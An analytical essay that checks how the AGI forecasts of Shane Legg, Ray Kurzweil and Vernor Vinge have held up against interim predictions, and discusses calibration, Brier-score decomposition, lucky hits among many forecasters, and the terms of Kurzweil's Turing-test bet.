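Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2019. Separate neural networks could recognize images, transcribe speech, control a robot hand and write passable paragraphs, but no single one did all of this. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, one neural network that played video games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Some people think Gato fulfilled the prediction about two and a half years late. They add that someone could probably have built it by 2019 if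 they had seriously tried.

However, Gato could not process sound, one of the four abilities on Legg's list. It had learned mainly by imitating recordings of more specialized programs, and it usually needed further demonstrations before it could do a new task. On a strict reading, the prediction probably came true only in 2025, five years late, when Google DeepMind adapted its Gemini model, which already handled speech, images and text, to control robots. It also doesn't help Legg's case much that nobody had tried, because he had predicted what he would see rather than what would be possible, and someone could make the same excuse for a missed AGI date.

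In 2011 an interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He answered that we would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived, and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's 2015 system learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it trained a separate network for each, so it transferred nothing between games. In 2024 the company's SIMA agent learned to follow simple instructions in several three-dimensional games, and did nearly as well in a game it had not trained on. If SIMA meets the milestone, Legg's answer implies human-level AI by 2029. But following simple instructions is well short of playing a game to the end, so SIMA gives Legg's date only modest support.

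### Kurzweil: 86% or 42%

Kurzweil made far more predictions than the other two, and he has scored them himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" (likely to come true within a year or two), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure admirers often repeat. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, calling the figure "stunning".

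Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked other people to do the scoring. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer rated the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose to rate only the hits or only the misses. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, chose which statements to rate.

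Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, after calling for volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. This time 34 people made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements.

| Who scored | Predictions for | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
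| The second group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The gap between Kurzweil's 86% and Armstrong's 42% comes mostly from how people read the wording of the predictions. Lateness doesn't explain it, because Armstrong allowed every prediction two extra years, until 2011, which should have covered most of those that Kurzweil called essentially correct. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct partly because people carried iPods in their shirt pockets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as computers. Armstrong's instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* were to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.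 IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions hard to score.

The volunteers may have been too harsh, since some probably didn't know about products that Kurzweil, an inventor, had seen. But he had an obvious interest in a high score, so their figure is more believable. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

Even 42% is hard to interpret, because we don't know how well anyone else would have done. Some statements were bold and others nearly certain. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. Many of the predictions also rely on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. They should therefore count as far fewer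 than 147 tests.

Kurzweil's misses mostly came from expecting things too early, which matters more for the AGI date than the percentage does. All 34 volunteers who rated his predictions for 2019 agreed that five were false, and all five concerned lifelike virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. He expected circuits made of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. He expected a 20-petaflop supercomputer by 2009, but IBM's Sequoia, the machine he cited in his defense, began operating in 2012.

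He was also wrong about the price of computing, on which he based his AGI date. He had predicted that in 2019 a computer costing about 4,000 dollars in 1999 money, or roughly 6,000 dollars by then, would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares this with a high-end Apple desktop that performed 11 trillion operations per second, about 1,800 times fewer. This comparison overstates his error, because graphics cards offered much more computing for the money. Five of the best consumer cards of the time together cost about 6,000 dollars and could do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second, still about forty times fewer than he predicted.

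AGI arrives in 2039 if everything on Kurzweil's schedule comes ten years late, and in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he thought. Both dates assume that his errors were the same in every field, but a comment under Armstrong's results points out that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Live captions, speech recognition and translation apps became good enough for everyday use only in the late 2010s, and few people in 1999 would have expected them by extrapolating from the methods of the day. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 most computation would go into neural networks and genetic algorithms. This was too early, but it was much closer to what happened than most experts would have thought possible.

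This pattern is encouraging for Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, because AGI is mainly a software prediction. But it fits poorly with his argument for that date, because he was more confident about hardware than about software.

### Vinge: signs that the Singularity had failed

Vinge made few predictions with dates, but he described in some detail what we would see if he was wrong. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) suggested that Murphy's Law might limit the gains from Moore's law, so that the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. In that case, he said, large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too weak to support research on radically new hardware.

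Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) develops these symptoms into a scenario he called the Age of Failed Dreams. As programmers try to exploit ever more powerful computers, their projects fail more and more spectacularly. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical limit is in sight. In the scenario, nerds in old people's homes are asking by 2040 where the Singularity is.

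Demand for hardware has grown instead. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports Epoch AI's estimates that companies have installed AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100 chips, and that the amount they add each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

Vinge's sign that the Age of Failed Dreams had begun was a fall in demand for chips because software couldn't use them. The slowdown in the supercomputer rankings could easily be mistaken for that sign. TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) described "a flattening performance growth curve" and the fewest new machines since the list began. The November 2026 list set another record low, with 27 new systems out of 500, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new machines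 to AI data centers, which are taking the new hardware. The shortage therefore came from strong demand for chips elsewhere.

Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, did level off in the mid-2000s at around 3 billion cycles per second. This was close to the plateau Vinge had warned about in 1993, but manufacturers got around it by putting more processors on each chip. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg explained that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its speed, so a chip with 100 times as many processors, each running at a tenth of the speed, can do ten times the work for the same energy. This helps only programs that can split their work into many parts, such as neural networks.

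It is hard to say whether software failures got worse, because Vinge didn't say how many, or how large, would count. The British government gave up on a national system of patient records in 2011 after spending billions of pounds. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, somewhat like Vinge's example of a bug in an automated air-traffic system that sends a dozen planes to the same point. But neither failure came from an attempt to exploit much more powerful hardware. The most ambitious attempts to do that were the large AI training runs, which mostly succeeded.

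Vinge's logarithmic law was nearly right on one measure. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that ten times as much training computation reduced a language model's prediction error by only about a tenth. Under a logarithmic law, software would still improve at a steady rate rather than stagnate if hardware doubled every two years, because the logarithm of hardware would rise by the same amount each time. On other measures, improvement has been much faster. The length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, roughly as fast as training computation has grown. Vinge never said how to measure the effectiveness of software, so whether his law held depends on the measure used.

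On the whole, Vinge's signs of failure have not appeared, which is weak evidence for his forecast. The signs describe only one way he could be wrong, in which software never catches up with hardware. His date of 2030 would also be wrong if superhuman intelligence arrived in 2045 after decades of heavy investment, and in that case the signs might never appear. Suppose the chance of seeing none of them by now was 95% if the Singularity comes by 2030, and 75% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio in favor of his forecast is then only about 1.3.

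#### Sterling's reply

In 2010 Vinge said that things were on schedule. In 2013 Bruce Sterling, another science-fiction writer, wrote in an essay for Edge that "All the symptoms are absent." He pointed out that computer hardware wasn't accelerating out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. He also argued that a Singularity had no business model and that nobody powerful wanted one. Google had just hired Kurzweil, but Sterling thought a commercial company would never pay to end the human era. Vinge had predicted that a future without a Singularity would bring more technology than anyone could properly use, and Sterling thought this was happening.

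Sterling and Vinge could both have been right about the facts, because they looked at different evidence. Vinge (2010) cited inputs such as petaflop computers, which kept up with Moravec's projection, and hundreds of thousands of researchers pursuing several paths. Sterling looked at what the effort was producing and who would pay for it. In 2013 there was little evidence either that the Singularity had failed or that it was on its way.

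Vinge should have given the lack of results some weight, because his forecast window had opened in 2005. But it was only weak evidence if, as he thought, self-aware machines would come some time after brain-scale hardware.

Sterling's argument about money has held up worst. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a year after he wrote, and companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. He wrongly assumed that a company would have to want a Singularity to pay for one. Companies paid for better search, translation and software, and each improvement brought in money for the next. Vinge had described much the same incentive in 1993.

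### What a missed prediction should do to the final date

When an interim prediction comes true late, the effect on the AGI date depends on how the two are connected. If AGI requires the earlier event and the remaining work still takes as long as the forecaster expected, the AGI date should slip by the same number of years. If the delay shows that progress in general is slower than he expected, the whole schedule should stretch in proportion. If AGI doesn't depend on the event, the date shouldn't move. The table gives the revised dates for the first two cases, starting from Legg's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029.

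| Missed prediction | Late by | AGI slips by the same delay | The schedule stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: exaflop computer by the end of 2020 | 1.4 years | 2029 | 2030 |
| Legg: proto-AGI by the end of 2019, if Gato counts | 2.4 years | 2030 | 2032 |
| Legg: the same, if only the 2025 robots count | 5.2 years | 2033 | 2038 |
| Kurzweil: 20-petaflop computer by 2009 | About 3 years | 2032 | 2038 |

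Legg could reasonably keep his AGI date after his supercomputer prediction missed, because he didn't think computing power was the obstacle and the prediction didn't miss on the measure closer to AI. A late proto-AGI would be a stronger reason to change the date, because it is hard to see how AGI could arrive on time if a much simpler version of it was late.

The miss also affects the probability of AGI by 2028, and here it matters how late the proto-AGI turned out to be. These figures are invented:

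| Proto-AGI arrives | If AGI comes by 2028 | If AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2019 | 90% | 70% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 8% | 12% |
| After 2022 | 2% | 18% |

On 1 January 2020, a forecaster with these views knows only that the proto-AGI is late. The likelihood ratio is 10/30, or one third, so her probability falls from 50% to 25%. If she then accepts Gato as a proto-AGI in 2022, the ratio for the whole history is 8/12, or two thirds, and her probability recovers to 40%. Without Gato, the ratio is 2/18 and her probability drops to 10%. A near miss should therefore lower a forecaster's probability, but far less than a long delay. Other good news could easily have offset the drop for Legg by 2023. He doesn't seem to have discussed the miss in public when the deadline passed, so we can't tell whether he took it into account.

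By his original calculation, Kurzweil's miss on the price of computing should have changed his forecast more. If a $6,000 machine was between 40 and 1,800 times too slow in 2019, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a machine at that price would reach the speed he predicted between about 2030 and 2041. Adding the six to nine years he had allowed for software gives AGI between 2036 and 2050. If he replied that AI companies have been able to pay for expensive hardware, that would mean cheap hardware was the wrong starting point, and he would need a new calculation to explain why the answer is still 2029.

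In 2010 Kurzweil also considered how late he could be about AI and still claim success. In a film he made, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepted that he would then lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but said his vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. Allowing four years on a thirty-year prediction is roughly consistent with the year or two he allowed on ten-year predictions. His 2029 should therefore be read as something like "2029 or a few years after", a weaker claim than the one he usually makes.

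### Reasons that changed while the year stayed

Legg and Kurzweil both expected the brain to guide AGI research, Kurzweil through detailed scans and Legg through neuroscience combined with machine learning. In 2009, Legg listed several techniques for the part of an AGI that would perform the functions of the cortex. The first was deep belief networks, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce the patterns in their data, usually one layer at a time.

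Neither forecaster had described language models, the systems that came closest to AGI. Researchers mostly stopped using deep belief networks in the early 2010s, once they could train large networks without them. Kurzweil had expected a detailed scan of a whole human brain to be possible by 2020 to 2025, but in 2024 the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult animal's brain was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

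Legg was right about more than the list of techniques suggests. He expected the substitute for the cortex, due by about 2019, to consist of "generative models". Language models are generative models because they learn to produce text like the text they have seen, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019. It would be generous to call GPT-2 a substitute for the cortex, but the prediction was roughly right. Learning from rewards also became important, first in AlphaGo and later in training language models. Legg was also right to doubt how soon research on the cortex would help.

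One way to defend both men is to say that their dates never depended on the route. Legg has explained that Kurzweil's 1999 book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would become more and more valuable, so more people would look for such algorithms and somebody would probably find some. This argument works just as well for transformers as for deep belief networks. It isn't only hindsight, because Legg made part of it in his 2009 post, and he had chosen his date long before he learned much neuroscience. (If he got the main idea from Kurzweil, their similar dates are closer to one forecast than to two that agree.)

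By 2025 Kurzweil was giving a similar defense. In the conversation that TWiT summarized, he based his confidence on the growth of computing power per dollar and on his 86% score. He picked AlphaGo Zero as a turning point because it learned Go from only the rules, without using brain scans.

The other reading is that both men kept their dates even though their reasons for them no longer held. Computing power and incentives are grounds for thinking that AGI will probably come within a few decades, but they don't favor 2028 over 2038. To pick a year, a forecaster also needs to estimate how long the algorithms will take, and both men based those estimates on particular routes. When researchers took a different route, those estimates no longer applied. A new estimate might have given the same year, but only by coincidence, and neither man has published one.

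The general argument has held up well and justified expecting AGI decades earlier than most experts did, but the specific arguments that made the dates precise did not hold up. A forecaster who noticed this in the 2010s could have kept 2028 or 2029 as a central guess but should have put more probability on both earlier and later years. Legg's 2011 answers ranged from 2018 to 2050, which was already about as wide a range as the general argument warranted. Kurzweil has never published a range, so he could show that he had become less certain only by changing the year.

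## Whether one date can show good calibration

A sceptic would say that AGI arriving in 2029 wouldn't show that Kurzweil was a superb forecaster, though many people would say it did. On this view, a single event can't show good calibration, because calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, and AGI will arrive for the first time only once.

On a strict definition, the sceptic is right that one date can't show good calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated at probability p if, among the events to which she gives probability p, the fraction that happen settles close to p as the number of events grows. The sample has to be fairly large to distinguish good calibration from bad. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events 70% each will see between five and nine of them happen about 92% of the time. But a forecaster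 whose "70%" events happen only half the time will still get a result in that range 62% of the time. With one event, the frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so it can't match a forecast of 70% however well she judged the evidence.

The statistician Philip Dawid gave a stricter definition of calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). It applies to any endless series of a forecaster's predictions selected using only what she knew beforehand, such as all her forecasts for Mondays. As the series grows, the gap between her average probability and the fraction of events that happen must shrink toward zero. Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates by Bayes' theorem, and learns each result before making the next forecast, must be certain that she will pass this test in the long run. Her certainty doesn't show anyone else that she is well calibrated, because she can update correctly and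 still be badly calibrated if her starting beliefs were poor enough. Others have to check her forecasts against results, and someone forecasting AGI gets no results for decades.

Splitting one date into many forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Legg has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 several times, but the same outcome will settle all of those forecasts. Suppose a woman has announced every January since 1950 that there is a 1% chance of AGI arriving that year. If it arrives in 2029, she will have made 80 forecasts of 1% and seen one event, a frequency of 1.25%. Her calibration would look excellent even if she had never read anything about AI.

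### What calibration leaves out

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which makes it easier to see how little a forecaster has to know to be well calibrated. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is half the score used in the tournament table.

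Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

calibration error = average of (p − f)²

discrimination = average of (f − b)²

base-rate uncertainty = b(1 − b)

For each forecast, p is the stated probability, f is the fraction of events given that probability that happened, and b is the base rate, the fraction of all the events that happened. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so forecasters who answer the same questions differ only in calibration and discrimination.

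Suppose companies announce 100 new technologies, each with a deadline, and 30 arrive on time. Three people forecast them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for every technology | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Beth | 90% for 20 technologies, of which 18 arrive, and 15% for the other 80, of which 12 arrive | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Carl | 100% for Beth's 20 and 0% for the other 80 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

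Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she knows only how often companies meet their deadlines, so she would give the same forecast for a working prototype and a rough sketch. Carl is overconfident and so less well calibrated, but his forecasts are much more useful because he can tell which technologies are likely to arrive.

The tournament that Atanasov and colleagues analysed shows the same thing with real forecasters. The groups with the best and worst Brier scores differed by 0.140, of which better discrimination accounts for 0.119 and better calibration for only 0.021.

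So a forecast can stay unchanged for decades and be well calibrated, as Anna's does. Calling someone calibrated is weaker praise than saying they used the evidence, and the argument about Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg is mostly about whether they did.

Murphy's formula also shows the problem with judging calibration from a single event. The base rate and f are then both 0 or both 1, so discrimination and uncertainty are zero. The whole score is calibration error, and the "best calibrated" forecaster is whoever said 100% and happened to be right.

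### Forecasts that missed

Many people have named dates for AGI, so one correct date is weaker evidence of good calibration. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

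The predicted dates for AGI varied widely and were often fifty years apart. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years ahead, picked by 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts. The pattern was similar for the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, all of them wrong. That similarity is less damning than it sounds, because predictions with long horizons hadn't had time to fail. The 15 predictions also failed for the same reason, that nobody had built AGI by 2012, so they are not 15 separate pieces of evidence that AI forecasters are incompetent.

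Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little sign of it. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

Some of the missed dates came from very distinguished people. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists a number of them:

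- Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.
- I. J. Good's forecast of 1965, which Vinge quoted, expired at the end of the century.
- Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected in 1970 to see a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.
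- Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

Good's forecast doesn't really belong with the others, because he called his machine only more probable than not. If he meant something like 55%, a miss is unsurprising, because nearly half of a calibrated forecaster's predictions at that level would fail. Moravec is the most interesting case because Vinge relied on his hardware projections. Those projections held up well, but the humanlike computers he forecast for 2010 did not arrive, and by the end of the 1990s he had moved his date to about 2040. Two people could therefore start from much the same projections and name dates twenty years apart. If we had picked our examples in 2005, Moravec's original date would have looked as worthy of study as Vinge's.

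If 100 people each pick a fixed year at random from 2001 to 2100, at least one will almost certainly come close to the right year by luck. If AGI arrives in 2029, for example, each person has a 5% chance of having picked a year within two years of it. On average, five people will have done so, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will have.

A hit should still raise our trust in the forecaster, but how far we should then trust them depends on what we knew beforehand. If a forecaster with real insight has a 40% chance of coming within two years, and one without it has a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio is 8. If we thought beforehand that 1% of the people naming dates had real insight, a hit raises the probability for this one to 7%. If we thought it was 20%, perhaps because the forecaster had given good reasons and got other predictions right, a hit raises it to 67%. If we found the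 forecaster through the hit itself, it is a mistake to start from 20%.

Real forecasters don't scatter their dates evenly, and this makes some hits less impressive. In the database, 36% of the dates fell in the ten-year band from 16 to 25 years ahead, or about 3.6% for each year. Someone who made a typical guess in 2009 would therefore have had about an 18% chance of naming a year from 2027 to 2031. A forecaster with a 40% chance of naming one of those years has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 compared with that typical guess. Legg's mean of 2028 was 19 years away when he published it, near the middle of the band. Armstrong's method converts Vinge's window to 2017, which was 24 years away and also in the band. Kurzweil's date was 30 years ahead in 1999, so he wasn't following the usual pattern. Legg's date of 2025 was also outside the band when he first settled on it, but only by about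 a year.

Keeping the date fixed counts in favor of all three, because a fixed date can turn out to be wrong, as Simon's did, and we can learn from the error.

#### Comparing two forecasts on one event

One event can't measure calibration, but it can support one forecast over another. Armstrong concluded from his data that everybody should be much less certain. In a talk also called *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) gave his own 80% range for AGI as roughly 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112. Legg's 2011 answers imply an 80% range of 2018 to 2050. The two ranges start about a year apart, but Armstrong's ends more than sixty years later.

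If each spread his 80% evenly over his range, Legg gave about 2.5% to any one year and Armstrong about 0.8%, so AGI in 2028 would favor Legg's forecast by about 3 to 1. Legg gave 10% to AGI arriving after 2050 and Armstrong gave about 62%, so that outcome would favor Armstrong's forecast by about 6 to 1. Either outcome would be some evidence about who was the better forecaster, but neither would settle it. A late arrival would count more against Legg's narrower forecast than AGI in 2028 would count for it.

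### Two more fixed forecasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also published a date in the 1990s that has stayed in print. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlines the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by 2033. He estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for the neuroscience.

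Unlike the other three, he then attached dated postscripts to the paper. In 1998 and 2000 he reported that hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead. In 2005 he noted that the fastest computer had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had meant to present only the case for an early date. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance.

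For ten years, a reader could easily have taken 2033 for Bostrom's best guess. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists it as a pending prediction, and the wording it quotes includes a bracketed remark that Bostrom added in the 2008 postscript, where he corrected that impression. If he actually put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at, say, 40%, his Brier score will be 0.36 if it arrives by then and 0.16 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

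Rodney Brooks, a sceptical roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh review. He predicted that each development would happen "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. For example, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048.

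Brooks kept his dates the same because he had promised to score what he originally wrote, so the unchanged dates don't show that his beliefs stayed the same. He reported his changes of mind separately. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* has one section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him. If Kurzweil had done this, we would know much more about what he thought in 2012 or 2020.

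His method has its own weakness, however, because "no earlier than 2048" counts as correct in every annual review as long as the event hasn't happened. Thirty good reviews would amount to one prediction that hasn't failed yet. He also gave no percentages, so we can't tell from his many predictions whether he was calibrated. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks announced that he would keep writing yearly updates but drop the old tables, because fewer of the dates were coming due and many technologies had developed in ways nobody expected in 2018. Both reasons are sensible, but other people will have to score the remaining dates, which are distant and include those that matter most for AGI.

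With Brooks on the list, at least one forecaster with a fixed date is almost certain to look farsighted. People will quote Kurzweil if AGI arrives in 2029, or Brooks if no robot can match a dog by 2048.

### How to score the dates

#### Kurzweil's wager

Kurzweil's 2029 is the only date with written rules for deciding whether it came true. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms of his bet with Mitch Kapor. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses three judges and three human "foils". Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of four candidates, the computer and the three foils, for a total of 24 hours per trial. All candidates may lie about themselves.

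Kurzweil wins if a computer meets two conditions before the end of 2029. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two foils.

This test is hard to pass even for a computer that the judges can't tell from a person. Suppose each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. The computer has to finish in the top half of the ranking, which would happen half the time without ties and about 56% of the time with them. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If it needs to pass one out of three, it succeeds 92% of the time. If it needs two, the figure is 59%, and if it needs all three, 18%. Kurzweil could therefore be right about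 the technology and still lose because of the number the committee chooses. He can reduce this risk by paying for extra sessions before the final one in 2029.

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet. More than a year ago, 524 people on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) collectively put the chance at 85%. Kurzweil has also been fairly strict about what counts as passing. When contest organisers announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he published a poor conversation he had had with it and did not claim the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

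If Kurzweil wins his bet with Kapor, the publicity will overstate what the win shows about his calibration. If they staked equal amounts, the bet makes sense for anyone who thinks their chance of winning is above 50%. Someone who was 51% sure and someone who was certain would both have accepted it, so the result won't show how far above 50% his confidence was.

#### Brockman, Huang and Legg

Legg's forecast has no committee to decide whether it came true, and the argument of September 2026 shows why that matters. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term once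 had a legal meaning in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but by then it no longer did.

Five days later Huang said that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such claim that year, and TechSpot linked it to his commercial interests in the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips. Brockman had a product to launch, and Legg works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so none of the three was a neutral judge.

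OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). Legg said that Astra fell short of OpenAI's own standard, which 凤凰网 reports as covering only cognitive work. That version is easier to meet than the charter's, which doesn't exclude plumbing or nursing. Brockman offered a personal judgment but no test result, so outsiders could not settle the matter.

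Accepting the announcement would have made Legg's forecast nearly right, because it would have put AGI only a year after 2025, his most likely year. He rejected it, which is modest evidence that he takes his definition seriously.

Disagreement about the arrival date also makes lucky hits more common. Suppose people in the 2030s still can't agree whether AGI arrived in 2026, in 2030 or somewhere in between. Any date from 2024 to 2032 is within two years of somebody's answer. An average of nine of the 100 people who chose their years at random could then claim success, instead of five.

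Even if people agreed on whether AGI had arrived, the answer couldn't count for or against Legg's long-standing forecast of "50% by 2028", because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. After seventeen years of publishing AGI forecasts, Legg has provisionally given a 65% chance of minimal AGI by a fixed deadline. This forecast will score better, at 0.12, if minimal AGI arrives in time, and worse, at 0.42, if it doesn't.

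#### Vinge's surprise

Scorers can get three different dates from Vinge's 1993 paper. Armstrong's midpoint method gives 2017. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions uses the abstract's phrase "within thirty years" and marks Vinge as wrong in 2023. Vinge's own range ends in 2030, which is the fairest choice because he kept repeating that range. The abstract is also harder to score than it looks, because in it Vinge predicts only the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and someone could argue that those means already existed in 2023 but nobody had finished using them.

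Read as a forecast, "surprised if after 2030" means he gave a low probability, barring a catastrophe, to superhuman intelligence arriving after 31 December 2030 or never arriving. A machine that was superhuman only at mathematics or Go would presumably not count, though he didn't specify how general the intelligence had to be.

If the deadline passes, the miss will count against Vinge, even though a defender could argue that he allowed for surprises and that a calibrated forecaster should be surprised now and then. Suppose he meant a 10% chance of a later arrival, and another forecaster in 1993 gave it 50%. A later arrival would favor the other forecaster by a factor of 5, while arrival by 2030 would favor Vinge by a factor of only 1.8.
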